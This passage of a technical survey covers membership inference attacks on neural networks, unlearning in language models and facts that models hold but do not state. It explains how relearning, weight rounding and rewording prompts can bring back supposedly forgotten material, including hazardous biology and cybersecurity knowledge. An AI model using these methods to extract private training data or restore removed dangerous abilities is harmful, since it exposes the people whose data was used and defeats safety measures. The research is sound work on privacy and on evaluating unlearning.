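How tight the bound is depends on how the errors are distributed across images. Suppose a network correctly classifies all training images and 95 percent of new ones, so the gap is 0.05. In one case, 5 percent of images are so unusual that the network always gets them wrong unless it has trained on them. About 10 percent of pairs then contain such an image and reveal their coin completely, so the bound is about 0.11. In another case, every image has the same 5 percent chance of being misclassified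 if left out. Each pair then reveals a twentieth of a bit about its coin, and the bound is 0.26.

### Measured gaps and bounds

Harutyunyan and colleagues first computed the bound for a small convolutional network with about 200,000 weights, trained with a fixed random seed to tell handwritten fours from nines. Even with 75 training examples, the bound was informative and not far from the measured gap. Making every layer four times wider, which brought the network to about 3 million weights, changed little. They then fine-tuned ResNet-50, a much larger image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The bound was about three times the gap throughout. With 20,000 training images, the gap was 5 percent and the bound was 16 percent. Bounds based on the weights would be infinite or trivial here.

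Comparing the two kinds of bound required adding noise to the training. In stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, each step includes some Gaussian noise, which keeps the information in the weights finite and makes it possible to use a bound that Negrea and colleagues had derived from that information. For ResNet-50 on the same number of images, the gap after one pass through the data was around 0.02, the bound from the predictions was about 0.1, and the bound from the weights was about 0.45. On the handwritten digits, the weight-based bound was tighter for the first 12 passes but later rose to very high values, while the prediction-based bound stayed close to the gap.

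The prediction-based bound was weakest early in training, when it was large although there was hardly any gap. Information measures any way the predictions depend on the coins, including effects that cancel out in the average error. If training on an image makes the network more accurate on some images and less accurate on others, an observer can learn about the coins from both changes, but the gap may stay at zero. Harutyunyan and colleagues mention that the bound could be improved early in training, but don't establish whether effects cancelled out this way in their experiments.

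They also derive a version for deterministic training from how much the outputs change when one example is replaced. As with the measures for single examples, this requires smoothing, here by adding noise of width σ to the predictions. Let β be the typical (root-mean-square) change in the output on an example when another example takes its place in the training set, and let the loss change by at most γ per unit of output. For a single output, the information then contributes β/σ to the bound, and the noise itself can change the losses by 2γσ. The best choice of σ gives

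expected gap ≤ 2·√(2γβ)

With β = 0.01 and γ = 1, this bound is 0.28. A direct argument gives a much tighter one. The example is new to the model trained without it, so the expected gap is the average difference between the two models' losses on that example, which is at most γβ = 0.01. The information-based bound is loose when an example has little effect on the outputs, because a small effect can only make a small difference to the loss, but its contribution to the bound is under a square root, which makes small numbers larger.

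### Accurate models that cannot avoid revealing their data

The threshold classifier did not need to store its training set, but for some problems every accurate learner must retain a lot of information about its data. Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, prove this for problems where the loss is a convex function of the weights, so that any local minimum is also a global minimum. Getting within ε of the lowest possible loss on new data takes a number of examples proportional to 1/ε². They construct a problem for which any learner this accurate has, on some distribution of data, a CMI that is also proportional to 1/ε². If the learner uses no more examples than it needs, an observer can therefore identify a constant fraction of them, and the CMI bound stays constant however small the true error is.

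Estimating a mean in many dimensions shows how a small difference in loss can reveal which examples were used in training. Suppose each example is a list of 10,000 numbers, each 0.01 or −0.01 at random. The model is the average of 100 such lists, and its loss on an example is half the squared distance between the two. Each training example makes up a hundredth of the average, which brings the average slightly closer to it. The loss is therefore about 0.495 on training examples and 0.505 on new ones. With so many dimensions, these losses vary by only about 0.001 by chance, so someone who sees only the losses can tell the two groups apart almost without error.

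The prediction-based bound also fails in this example, because the information is fully visible in the losses even though it has little effect on their size. If the true mean is zero, a learner that always outputs zero is accurate and reveals nothing about its training examples. But Attias and colleagues show that, in the problems they study, no learner can be accurate and avoid this difficulty on every distribution.

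Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓp Stochastic Convex Optimization*, ask how accurate a learner must be before its training examples become identifiable. They compare such learners with differentially private ones, which use enough randomness that adding or removing any one example hardly changes the distribution of the result. For several ways of measuring distances between weights, including the usual one, they find a sharp change near the lowest error that private learners can reach. Above that error, there are learners from which no observer can reliably identify a single example. Below it by a factor that grows with the logarithm of n, there are problems on which any learner that uses its data efficiently leaves a constant fraction of the examples identifiable. They also note that, for some of these problems, the best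 test for identifying training examples needs only the loss.

For classifiers with VC dimension d, by contrast, Voitovych and colleagues show that accurate learning can leave no more than about d·log²n of the n training examples identifiable, which is a tiny share of a large dataset. For threshold classifiers, that number can be held to a constant. Depending on the learning rule, an accurate threshold classifier can leave almost none of its training examples identifiable, or all of them.

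### The case for the loss alone

In membership inference, the practical form of the test, an observer has a trained model and a single candidate example, and must say whether the example was in the training set. The best possible test using the weights is at least as good as the best possible test using only the outputs, but researchers dispute whether it is any better.

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, argue that it is not. They assume that training draws the weights at random with a probability density

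p(W | D) ∝ exp( −(total loss on D) / T )

where the temperature T controls how random the result is. Let z be the candidate and D′ the rest of the training set, which the observer is assumed to know for now. If z was not in training, the density of the weights is p(W | D′). If it was, the density is

p(W | D′)·exp( −ℓ(W, z)/T ) / c

where ℓ(W, z) is the loss on z, and c is the average of exp(−ℓ/T) over models trained on D′ alone. When one divides the second density by the first, p(W | D′) cancels. The evidence that z was in training, as a log-odds ratio, is

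(τ − ℓ(W, z)) / T, with τ = −T·log c

The weights affect the evidence that z was used in training only through the loss on z. τ is roughly the loss expected on z from a model that never trained on it, so a low loss is evidence of membership only if models that didn't train on z have a higher loss on it. With τ = 0.3, T = 0.1 and a loss of 0.1, the evidence is (0.3 − 0.1)/0.1 = 2 nats, or odds of about 7 to 1. When the observer doesn't know D′, Sablayrolles and colleagues average over its possible values, and in their practical tests they assume that τ hardly depends on D′.

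The result depends heavily on the assumed density, which is the same for any two settings of the weights that compute the same function. This assumption rules out the possibility that the weights reveal anything about the data that the function does not. In the network a·b·x, (2, 3) and (6, 1) would be equally likely whatever the data were, so the position along the curve ab = 6 could not hold any information about the data. The later digits of the threshold classifier would also be random. Xu and Raginsky show that penalising the information in the weights during training leads to the Gibbs algorithm, which gives a density of this kind. The loss is therefore enough for a training procedure that stores as little as it can for the accuracy it reaches, but few people train networks that way.

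### The case for the weights

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) object in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that stochastic gradient descent does not produce this density. Langevin dynamics would produce it, given carefully chosen noise and steps that shrink towards zero, but ordinary training takes a finite number of fairly large steps. They derive the density for ordinary training by assuming that training has settled near a minimum where the loss is roughly quadratic and not zero, and that removing one example changes neither the curvature there nor the lowest loss.

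In their result, the evidence that a candidate example was in the training set depends on the loss and also on the gradients and the curvature matrix H, which an observer can compute only from the weights. One added term is the size of the shift in the weights that influence functions predict from training on the candidate. Another compares the direction of that shift with the position of the weights relative to the minimum of the loss on the other examples. If the weights lie off that minimum in the direction that training on the candidate would have moved them, the candidate was probably in the training set.

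The two sides differ mainly in how they expect the weights to scatter around a minimum. In the density Sablayrolles and colleagues use, the scatter is proportional to H⁻¹, so it is very wide in flat directions and hides any shift that an example causes there. In the formula Suri and colleagues use, with small steps and no weight decay, the scatter is nearly equal in all directions, because the random batches cause more noise where the curvature is high. Shifts in flat directions are then easier to detect, although they hardly affect the outputs. In the two-feature model, the same change of noise made a hundredfold difference to the information about one example. That model is only an illustration, because it breaks two of the assumptions. It fits its data perfectly, and the example alone determines the curvature for its weight.

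The assumption about removing an example is a weak point. Suri and colleagues expect it to hold if the dataset is large and the example is not an outlier, but outliers are the examples that networks are most likely to memorise.

They tested their theory on small models. The table gives the probability that a test scores a random training example higher than a random unused one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The LiRA test compares the model's loss on a candidate example with the losses of many reference models, some trained with that example and some without it. This is a practical way to estimate τ.

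| Task and model | Loss alone | LiRA | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records, 32 hidden units | 0.531 | 0.644 | 0.703 |
| Odd and even digits, logistic regression | 0.500 | 0.568 | 0.542 |
| Items of clothing, 6 hidden units | 0.507 | 0.578 | 0.594 |

For the shopping records, the difference between the two tests is larger when very few false alarms are allowed. When each test wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the unused records, the weight-based test found 7.5 percent of the training records and LiRA found 1 percent.

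But the weight-based test was also given every other record in the training set, and LiRA was not. To separate the two advantages, Suri and colleagues gave a loss-based test the same records, on a smaller version of the shopping data. That test scored 0.737, and the weight-based test scored 0.791. LiRA scored 0.767 without the other records, only 0.024 below the weight-based test. The weight-based test did much worse without those records. These results support the claim that the loss is not always enough to identify training examples, but the measured advantage of having the weights is modest and comes from very small models.

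### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Later weight-based tests require less knowledge about the training data. *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2025) uses a result about the solutions that gradient descent tends to find. For certain ReLU networks that fit all their training data, the weights approach a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training example near the boundary between two classes. Similarly, the weights of the minimum-norm fit in linear regression are a weighted sum of the training inputs. The test measures how much each candidate example's gradient contributes to the network's weights. Examples that the network did not train on should contribute little.

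Golbari and colleagues compared this test with LiRA on ResNet-18 classifiers, at a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent. On the image dataset CINIC-10, with reference models that copied the original training set-up, LiRA identified 7.6 percent of the training images and the weight-based test 3.7 percent. They then withheld the training settings and the share of candidates that came from the training set, and mixed in images from other sources. LiRA's rate fell to 2.3 percent, while the weight-based test's rose to 5.3 percent. These changes should not have improved the weight-based test, and Golbari and colleagues suspect that the larger pool of candidates affected the measure. Averaged over all false-alarm rates, the two tests performed about equally well. The weight-based test works best when the candidates include the entire training set, but it remained competitive when they included only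 a tenth of it.

LiRA's lead under ideal conditions means that the known weight-based tests miss much of the information in the weights, since the outputs can't hold more, and that good reference models help a lot. Activations also seem useful. *LeakBoost* (Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) searches for an artificial image that produces nearly the same activations as the candidate, then applies an existing test to that image instead. The paper reports that this raised scores, on the table's scale, from 0.53–0.62 to 0.81–0.88.

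In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) conclude that prominent membership tests that use only a classifier's outputs pose a weak threat to privacy under realistic conditions. One of their requirements is that at least 95 percent of the examples a test flags were in the training set, when only a tenth of all candidates were. On the shopping records, with 0.1 percent false alarms, this share would be 89 percent for the weight-based test and 52 percent for LiRA. On CINIC-10, the weight-based test would reach 98 percent at its much lower false-alarm rate, but it would still miss about 95 percent of the training images.

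Access to the weights also varies. Golbari and colleagues point to the many models whose weights anyone can download. For commercial language models, *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) says such access is rarely realistic and notes that many services don't even provide the probabilities that a model assigns to its words. Without those probabilities, an observer cannot compute the loss on a candidate text, and so cannot run even the test that Sablayrolles and colleagues consider optimal.

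## Language models trained to forget

Developers sometimes need a trained model to lose part of what it learned, such as a person's private details, a copyrighted book or knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Retraining a large model from scratch without the material would work but costs too much. Unlearning instead changes the trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or abilities. A model can behave this way while the material is still in its weights. In *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) distinguish methods meant to remove knowledge from methods meant only to suppress it. They point out that data-protection law may require removal, while suppression may be enough to block harmful answers.

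### Two limits on what an attacker can recover

In the 2020 work of Golatkar and colleagues, the networks were image classifiers and the material to forget was a set of training images, D_f. Suppose that an attacker wants to learn some fact y about these images. Write S(w) for the weights after the forgetting procedure, and f for the network's outputs on the attacker's queries. Then

I(y; f) ≤ I(D_f; f) ≤ I(D_f; S(w))

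The left side is the information the attacker recovers. The middle is the limit for an attacker who can only query the model (a black-box attack), and the right side is the limit for an attacker who has the weights (a white-box attack).

Golatkar and colleagues bound both limits by comparing the network with a reference network trained without D_f. Their procedure adds Gaussian noise to the weights. If the noise has the same covariance Σ in both networks, the bounds are proportional to

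ΔwᵀΣ⁻¹Δw for the weights, and

Δfᵀ(JΣJᵀ)⁻¹Δf for the outputs

where Δw and Δf are the differences between the two networks, and J holds the gradients of the outputs with respect to the weights. JΣJᵀ is the part of the weight noise that reaches the outputs.

The bound for the weights is much larger because of the null space. The forgotten images may have moved the weights far in directions that hardly affect the outputs, and this distance counts fully in Δw but not in Δf. In the two-feature model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, the second training example moved the weights from (1, 0) to (1, 10), which is a change of 50 nats with unit noise on each weight. A query at (1, 0) returns 1 for both sets of weights, so its output gives no information about the change.

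Two queries with the same difference in outputs can reveal very different amounts because of the noise in the weights. The outputs are 1.1 and 1 at (1, 0.01), and 0.1 and 0 at (0, 0.01), so both differences are 0.1. At (1, 0.01), the noise in w₁ adds noise of about 1 to the output, and the query reveals 0.005 nats. At (0, 0.01), only the noise in w₂ reaches the output, adding noise of 0.01, and the query reveals all 50 nats. In the experiments, queries with the forgotten images revealed much more than queries with unrelated images.

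The forgetting procedure uses a linearised network to estimate where training without D_f would have ended. It moves the weights there, then adds noise to cover the remaining error. An earlier method without this estimate needed so much noise that it also destroyed what the network had learned from other images. Golatkar and colleagues tested the procedure on classifiers fine-tuned on 500 images, 25 of which they wanted to remove. One readout was the relearning time, the number of passes through the full dataset until the loss on the 25 images returned to its original level. They treat it as a rough measure of the information left in the weights. Continuing to train on only the other 475 images did poorly on this and every other readout.

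### Matching a model that never learned Korean

The procedure requires a matrix that grows with the square of the number of training examples, which makes it infeasible for a language model. Most methods for language models instead train the model to produce outputs like those of a model that never saw the material. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* what happens when the outputs match almost perfectly.

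Lee and colleagues trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what text each was trained on. The reference model had 100 million weights and was trained on a billion tokens (pieces of words) of English and a billion of Korean. A second model of the same design, the oracle, was trained only on the English. They then trained the reference model to match the oracle's predictions on both English and Korean text, by minimising the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. They did the same with a randomly initialised student model. In both cases the divergence fell towards zero.

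All three models then trained on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, which is less than 1 percent of the Korean text that the reference model had originally seen. Lee and colleagues repeated the test at ten learning rates and recorded the best result at each step, because an unsuitable learning rate could make a model seem to have forgotten more than it had. The converted reference model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle at every learning rate. The random student learned it about as slowly as the oracle.

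The two students had the same design and teacher but different starting weights. The random student learned only from the texts and the oracle's outputs on them. The converted model was also influenced by the original Korean text, because it started from the reference model's weights, and matching the oracle's outputs did not remove that influence.

The network a·b·x shows how identical outputs can hide such a head start. If a = 0, the output is zero for every x, whatever b is. Suppose unlearning has set a to 0 and left b at 6, while a network that never learned the task has a = 0 and b = 0.1. As both start to learn 6x, the product ab changes at a relative speed of a² + b², which is 36 for the first network and 0.01 for the second. The post *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, by one of the paper's authors, explains the fast relearning in the same way. The structure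 behind the ability is still there, and reconnecting it is the easiest way for training to restore the ability.

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of 300 million weights that learned arithmetic alongside English text. The goal was to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. This time the oracle trained for as many steps as the reference model, with more English in place of the multiplication and division. Again the converted model relearned quickly, and the random student and the oracle did not. The multiplication problems used only numbers from 1 to 20, so there were only 400 possible problems, and the relearning data could have taught many of them directly. High accuracy after relearning would therefore be weak evidence that the converted model had retained the ability, without the comparison to the oracle, which trained on the same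 relearning data and learned more slowly.

### Distilling an unlearned model into fresh weights

Anyone who had an oracle for a real model could use the oracle instead of unlearning. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced it with models produced by three standard unlearning methods. One raises the loss on the unwanted text, another trains the model towards giving every token equal probability on that text, and the third pushes the model's activations on that text in a random direction. All three also train the model to keep its other abilities.

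The methods worked, judging by the model's outputs. At the highest learning rate tried, training towards uniform guesses increased the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38 nats per token and the loss on English only from 4.94 to 4.99. Uniform guessing among the roughly 256,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary would give a loss of 12.45. The method that raises the loss directly increased the loss on Korean to 35 nats, far worse than guessing. A model that had never seen Korean would not be expected to do so badly, so these outputs show that someone made the model forget Korean. Golatkar and colleagues warned of a similar problem, which they call the Streisand effect, where a network draws attention to forgotten images by responding to them too differently from training images.

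The unlearned models quickly relearned the abilities they had been trained to forget. Lee and colleagues then trained randomly initialised students on these models' outputs, using unlabelled pretraining data. The students kept the wanted abilities and relearned the unwanted ones much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained only on filtered data. For arithmetic, the improvement was smaller when the teacher came from the activation method. That teacher was already worse than the one trained towards uniform guesses. Its accuracy was 62 percent rather than 80 percent on addition and subtraction, which it was meant to keep, and 6.8 percent rather than 1.3 percent on multiplication and division, which it was meant to forget.

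The data-processing inequality explains why distillation helps. Whatever the teacher's weights hold about Korean, a fresh student can receive only the part that shows in the teacher's outputs on the distillation texts. (That part can be larger than it looks, and distillation does carry hidden traits between some models.)

A fresh student has to learn English again from nothing, which is expensive. To save compute, Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

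w_start = (1 − α)·w + α·β·N

Here w is the unlearned weights and N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a network. With α = 0 the copy is undamaged, and with α = β = 1 it is a freshly initialised student. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight shrinks to 40 percent of its value and receives noise at 6 percent of the usual strength. Distillation then repairs the copy until it regains at least 95 percent of the teacher's performance on the wanted abilities or has gone through the pretraining data once. Because distillation trains the copy to match the teacher's outputs, it puts little pressure on the copy to relearn anything those outputs don't show.

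More damage made relearning slower and the repair longer. For Korean, resistance to relearning grew roughly in proportion to the compute used, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably, while the arithmetic models needed an α of at least 0.55. The strongest settings matched a model retrained on filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the compute and labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data. But Lee and colleagues measure compute in training steps, and each distillation step also runs the teacher, which typically adds about a third to the compute per step, so the real saving is probably smaller.

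Lee and colleagues also tried the method on Gemma-2-2B, a public model with two billion weights, using a benchmark of questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The method again slowed relearning, but the model scored 4.88 percent lower on a test of general knowledge, and other methods offered similar trade-offs. They suspect they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original pretraining.

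### Facts that nobody could guess

Training on Korean text teaches a model Korean, so relearning a language always mixes recovery with new learning. Isolated facts allow a stricter test, which Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, base on mutual information. For example, a model may have learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 rather than 1949. If unlearning has removed this fact, the unlearned weights would not be predictably different had the answer been 1949, which means that the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero.

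To estimate this, Deeb and Roger choose facts where knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others, and apply unlearning to all of them. They then train the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. This training may undo a general tendency to withhold facts of that kind, but it can't teach the model the facts in the test.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion weights. The facts were the years of twentieth-century events and the answers to general exam questions and questions on hazardous topics, with 628 facts for training and 157 for each test. Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods, at settings that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5 percent. In every case, accuracy on the held-out facts returned to at least 88 percent of what the original model achieved after the same training.

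The 88 percent figure compares accuracies that include correct guesses, so it is not the share of facts that were still there. The questions had four possible answers, so guessing gives 25 percent accuracy. If the original model scored 80 percent, a model with no trace of the facts would still reach 31 percent of that score, and a recovery of 88 percent would correspond to 70 percent accuracy. By Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to information, 70 percent accuracy on four equally likely answers requires an average of at least 0.64 bits of information about each answer, out of a possible 2. The weights may hold more information than this one readout found.

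Deeb and Roger checked the test on a model that lacked the facts and on one that had them, using invented people with random birthdays. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2 percent accuracy on the held-out ones after training on the others, so the training taught it little or nothing about them. To make a model in which the facts were certainly present, they trained only the first half of its layers on the birthdays, up to 98 percent accuracy, and then let unlearning change only the second half. Unlearning lowered accuracy to 35 percent, and training on the other birthdays brought it back to 83 percent.

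The test can still miss information if a model stores each fact in a separate place, because recovering some facts would then not recover the others. When a model learned the random birthdays in an extra round of training and then unlearned them in the usual way, two of the three methods left a recovery rate below 35 percent, which could mean either that the facts were removed or that the test missed them. Deeb and Roger suspect that such late additions are superficial and easy to reverse. They warn that the common practice of testing on freshly taught facts can make unlearning look more thorough than it is for facts from pretraining.

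### Rounding the weights

Developers often store a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. This step, called quantization, can bring back forgotten material without any further training. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how well models trained to forget news text or the Harry Potter novels could still reproduce the text or answer questions about it. Models trained with methods designed to protect their other abilities retained an average of 21 percent of the forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83 percent after their weights were rounded to 4 bits.

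In the simplest scheme, N-bit rounding moves each weight to the nearest multiple of

step = (largest weight) / 2ᴺ⁻¹

If the largest weight is 1, 4-bit rounding uses steps of 0.125. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.30 to 0.31, both values round to 0.25 and the change is lost. At 8 bits the step is about 0.008, and the two values stay distinct. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that changes smaller than half a step are likely to disappear. For a weight at a random position between steps, a change of 0.01 has an 8 percent chance of surviving 4-bit rounding.

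Unlearning methods tend to be designed to change a model only slightly. Zhang and colleagues note that their learning rates are usually at least ten times lower than those of ordinary training, and that most methods also penalise changes in the model's behaviour on text it isn't meant to forget. The unlearned model's weights therefore stay close to the original's, and rounding them erases the difference.

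This result is stronger evidence of retained information than fast relearning is. Simple rounding uses no training text, and anyone with the unlearned weights can do it. By the data-processing inequality, any forgotten material in the rounded model's outputs must already have been in the unlearned weights.

Rounding the weights undoes some newer methods less. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery after rounding to 8 or 4 bits. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that its models still reproduced little of the forgotten text at 4 bits, although their score on questions about the news articles rose by 9 points, to 29 out of 100. Such results show only that unlearning changed the weights by more than rounding does, and even a large change can hide material without removing it.

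### What else could explain fast relearning

Relearning speed is an indirect measure of stored information. The network a·b·x learns any new slope almost three times as fast from the weights (6, 1) as from (2, 3), though neither pair stores the new slope. So a network may relearn Korean quickly because it learns everything quickly.

Related skills are one possible reason. The reference model had trained on twice as much text as the oracle, and on two languages instead of one. Either difference could make it faster at learning any language. The oracle controls for knowing English but not for these differences. A better control would be a model trained first on English and another language, such as Japanese, then trained to match the same oracle, and finally trained on Korean.

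Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, ran a comparison of this kind with speech recognition. They were inspired by children adopted abroad, who lose their first language but later relearn its sounds faster than other people learn them. They trained models with 109 million weights to transcribe German, then switched abruptly to French. The German faded as training continued, though nobody tried to remove it. After 4,000 updates, the model predicted the next piece of a German transcript with 25.9 percent accuracy, hardly better than the 25.4 percent it reached with scrambled audio. Its final accuracy in French was 93.6 percent, compared with 93.7 percent for a model trained only on French.

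The control model started with English instead of German. When all the models then trained on German, the one that had started with German reached 70 percent accuracy in 14.3 percent fewer steps than the French-only model and 12.8 percent fewer than the control. Starting with English saved only about 1.7 percent of the steps, so most of the advantage was specific to German. Plantinga and colleagues also swapped groups of layers between the German-then-French and French-only models. The advantage shrank most when they swapped the earliest layers, which process basic features of sound.

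Relearning distinguished the two training histories better than the activations did. On German speech, the German-then-French model's activations resembled those of a German-only model 8.3 percent more than the baseline, compared with 6.3 percent for the control, and the margins of error overlapped. However, the reduction in relearning steps is modest and concerns speech sounds, so it doesn't show how much of Lee and colleagues' much more visible effect came from Korean text alone.

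Another possibility is that the new training teaches the material again. For Korean, the oracle controls for this because it trained on the same text. Deeb and Roger's held-out facts control for it more directly. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that even further training on general web text, not chosen for the forgotten topic, restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. The form of the text seems to matter too. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), training on text with the same sentence structure as the forgotten passages restored more of the forgotten material than training on text that resembled the test questions. This would make sense if unlearning had tied the suppression to the passages' wording rather than their content.

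The outputs may also have differed slightly. The divergence between the converted model and the oracle approached zero without reaching it, so the converted model might have kept a small bias towards Korean. If that bias gave the model its head start, the information was in function space all along, but was too weak to show up in an average over ordinary text.

The random student also matched the oracle imperfectly, and it had no head start, so a small mismatch is not enough by itself to produce one. But the direction of the mismatch might matter, since it could favour Korean in one student and be random in the other. The unlearned models' outputs were much less like the oracle's than the converted model's were, and fresh students distilled from them still relearned slowly. Any trace of Korean in those outputs therefore did not help the students much. The most direct check would be to distil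 the converted model into fresh weights and then train the result on Korean.

None of this rules out larger differences on inputs outside the test. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) studies a simplified model that unlearns with random labels and then trains on the retained data. The model can match a retrained one on all the retained data and still differ from it on other inputs close to the deleted examples. Fast relearning doesn't require a difference in outputs, though. The networks at (0, 6) and (0, 0.1) both output zero for every input, so in that case the head start exists only in the weights.

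Learning curves can give a figure in nats for the information the weights hold, which the number of steps saved does not measure. Suppose a sender transmits new Korean text in batches. The sender and receiver start with the same model, use the current model to encode and decode each batch, and then train on that batch. The length of the message is the sum of the losses on the batches, so the area between two models' learning curves is the number of nats that one set of weights saves compared with the other. For example, an average gap of 0.1 nats per token over 8 million tokens would save 800,000 nats. The figure covers only information that helps predict this text, and subtracting the effect of general skill still requires a good control.

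### Unlearning in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers now aim for resistance to relearning. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes measuring forgetting by the delay before a model relearns, and introduces a method that uses noise to lengthen it. Deeb and Roger have reservations about such measures because no particular number of steps shows whether information was hidden or removed, and a method may slow further training without removing anything. When they tested a model designed to resist further training, the held-out facts still came back as fully as in the original model.

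Activations also suggest that much of the unlearned material remains in the model. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared each layer's response to the same text before and after unlearning. The responses hardly changed in the first two thirds of the layers, though they changed somewhat more for Chinese, and they diverged sharply only near the output. This is consistent with unlearning altering the last stage of processing and leaving the earlier structure intact, but similar activations don't prove that a particular fact is still there.

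In many cases, models can still output the material they were trained to forget, but ordinary test questions don't reveal it. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly each word of a question affects the answer. After unlearning, models that now answered wrongly tended to rely on different words than before. Changing only the prompt brought back part of the knowledge for all six unlearning methods. Since the weights stayed the same, the recovered knowledge was still in function space, on inputs that the usual benchmarks don't include.

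*K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) places invented personal data in a model and runs the model as an agent that reasons in steps and uses tools. The benchmark counts a secret as leaked if it appears in the reasoning, the tool calls or a summary, even if the final answer omits it. Yu and colleagues tested twenty published methods on secrets stored in the weights, and none demonstrably removed them. The only intervention that achieved selective forgetting corrupts the model's input and leaves the weights unchanged. One method that trains the model to decline such questions withstood every attempt to extract the secret. Unlike older benchmarks, *K-Bench* does not count this as forgetting, because a model can decline to state a secret it still holds.

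## Facts a language model holds but does not state

A language model may also fail to state facts even when nobody trained it to withhold them. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared what three models state in their outputs with what a simple classifier can read from their activations. By their measure, the activations contained on average 40 percent more factual knowledge than the outputs.

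### Knowledge as ranking

A single answer is a poor test of knowledge, since it depends on the wording of the question and on how the model samples its words. Gekhman and colleagues instead give many candidate answers a score and pair each correct answer with each plausible wrong one. The model's knowledge of the fact is then

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question, but the experiments used only one wording to save compute. If K = 1, the model has full knowledge of the fact according to that scoring method.

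External scorers use only the model's output probabilities. One is the probability that the model generates the answer, and another adjusts this for the answer's length. A third is the probability that the model answers yes when prompted to judge whether a proposed answer is correct. The internal scorer is a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. After the model has read the question and a candidate answer, the probe uses a weighted sum of one layer's activations to estimate whether the answer is correct. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal scorer gives a significantly higher average K than every external scorer.

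One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
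| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe gives "Volvo" a score of just 0.08, but K depends only on how the answers rank, and both correct answers score higher than all four wrong ones.

The other two models were Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model answered about 1,700 hard-to-guess questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The candidate answers were the model's most likely answer, 1,000 random samples, and the correct answer if the model had not produced it. For every model and type of question, the probe gave a higher average K than the best external scorer. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama, in relative terms, so a rise in K from 0.5 to 0.7 would count as 40 percent.

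The best external scorer was always the one that prompts the model to check an answer. It still measures function-space information, but on different inputs from the original questions. Papers differ on what counts as internal. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small model on Classical Chinese. The model's surprise, computed from output probabilities, was 2.4 times as high for invented historical events as for real ones, although it did not express more doubt about unfamiliar topics. They call this surprise internal, but it would be external under the definition in *Inside-Out* because it comes from output probabilities.

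### Answers that almost never come up

In 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet in 9 percent of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. Counting only the cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1 percent lowers the figure to 7.2 percent.

Luck is unlikely to explain many of these cases. The figures for the spouse questions imply more than 200 different candidates per question on average, so a scorer that ranked them at random would seldom put the right one first, except on questions with few candidates. "Never produced" is a slight exaggeration, because a language model gives every possible answer some probability. An answer with a probability of 0.3 percent would be missing from 1,000 samples about one time in twenty.

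The models' most likely answers were correct 21.2 percent of the time. Letting the probe choose among the sampled answers raised this to 23.7 percent, and adding the missing correct answers to the candidates raised it to 32.0 percent. A user could not achieve 32.0 percent, because someone has to supply the correct answer first. The probe shows that the model can help to recognise a correct answer, which is easier than producing one.

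### Does the probe find knowledge or supply it?

A classifier trained on enough labelled answers might learn the facts itself. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues used a linear probe and trained it on 2,000 questions that do not appear in the test. They also removed training questions that could give away a test answer, such as a question about the wife when the test asks about the husband, so the probe can't have learned from the training questions who wrote a particular book in the test. Training on half as many questions gave nearly the same performance.

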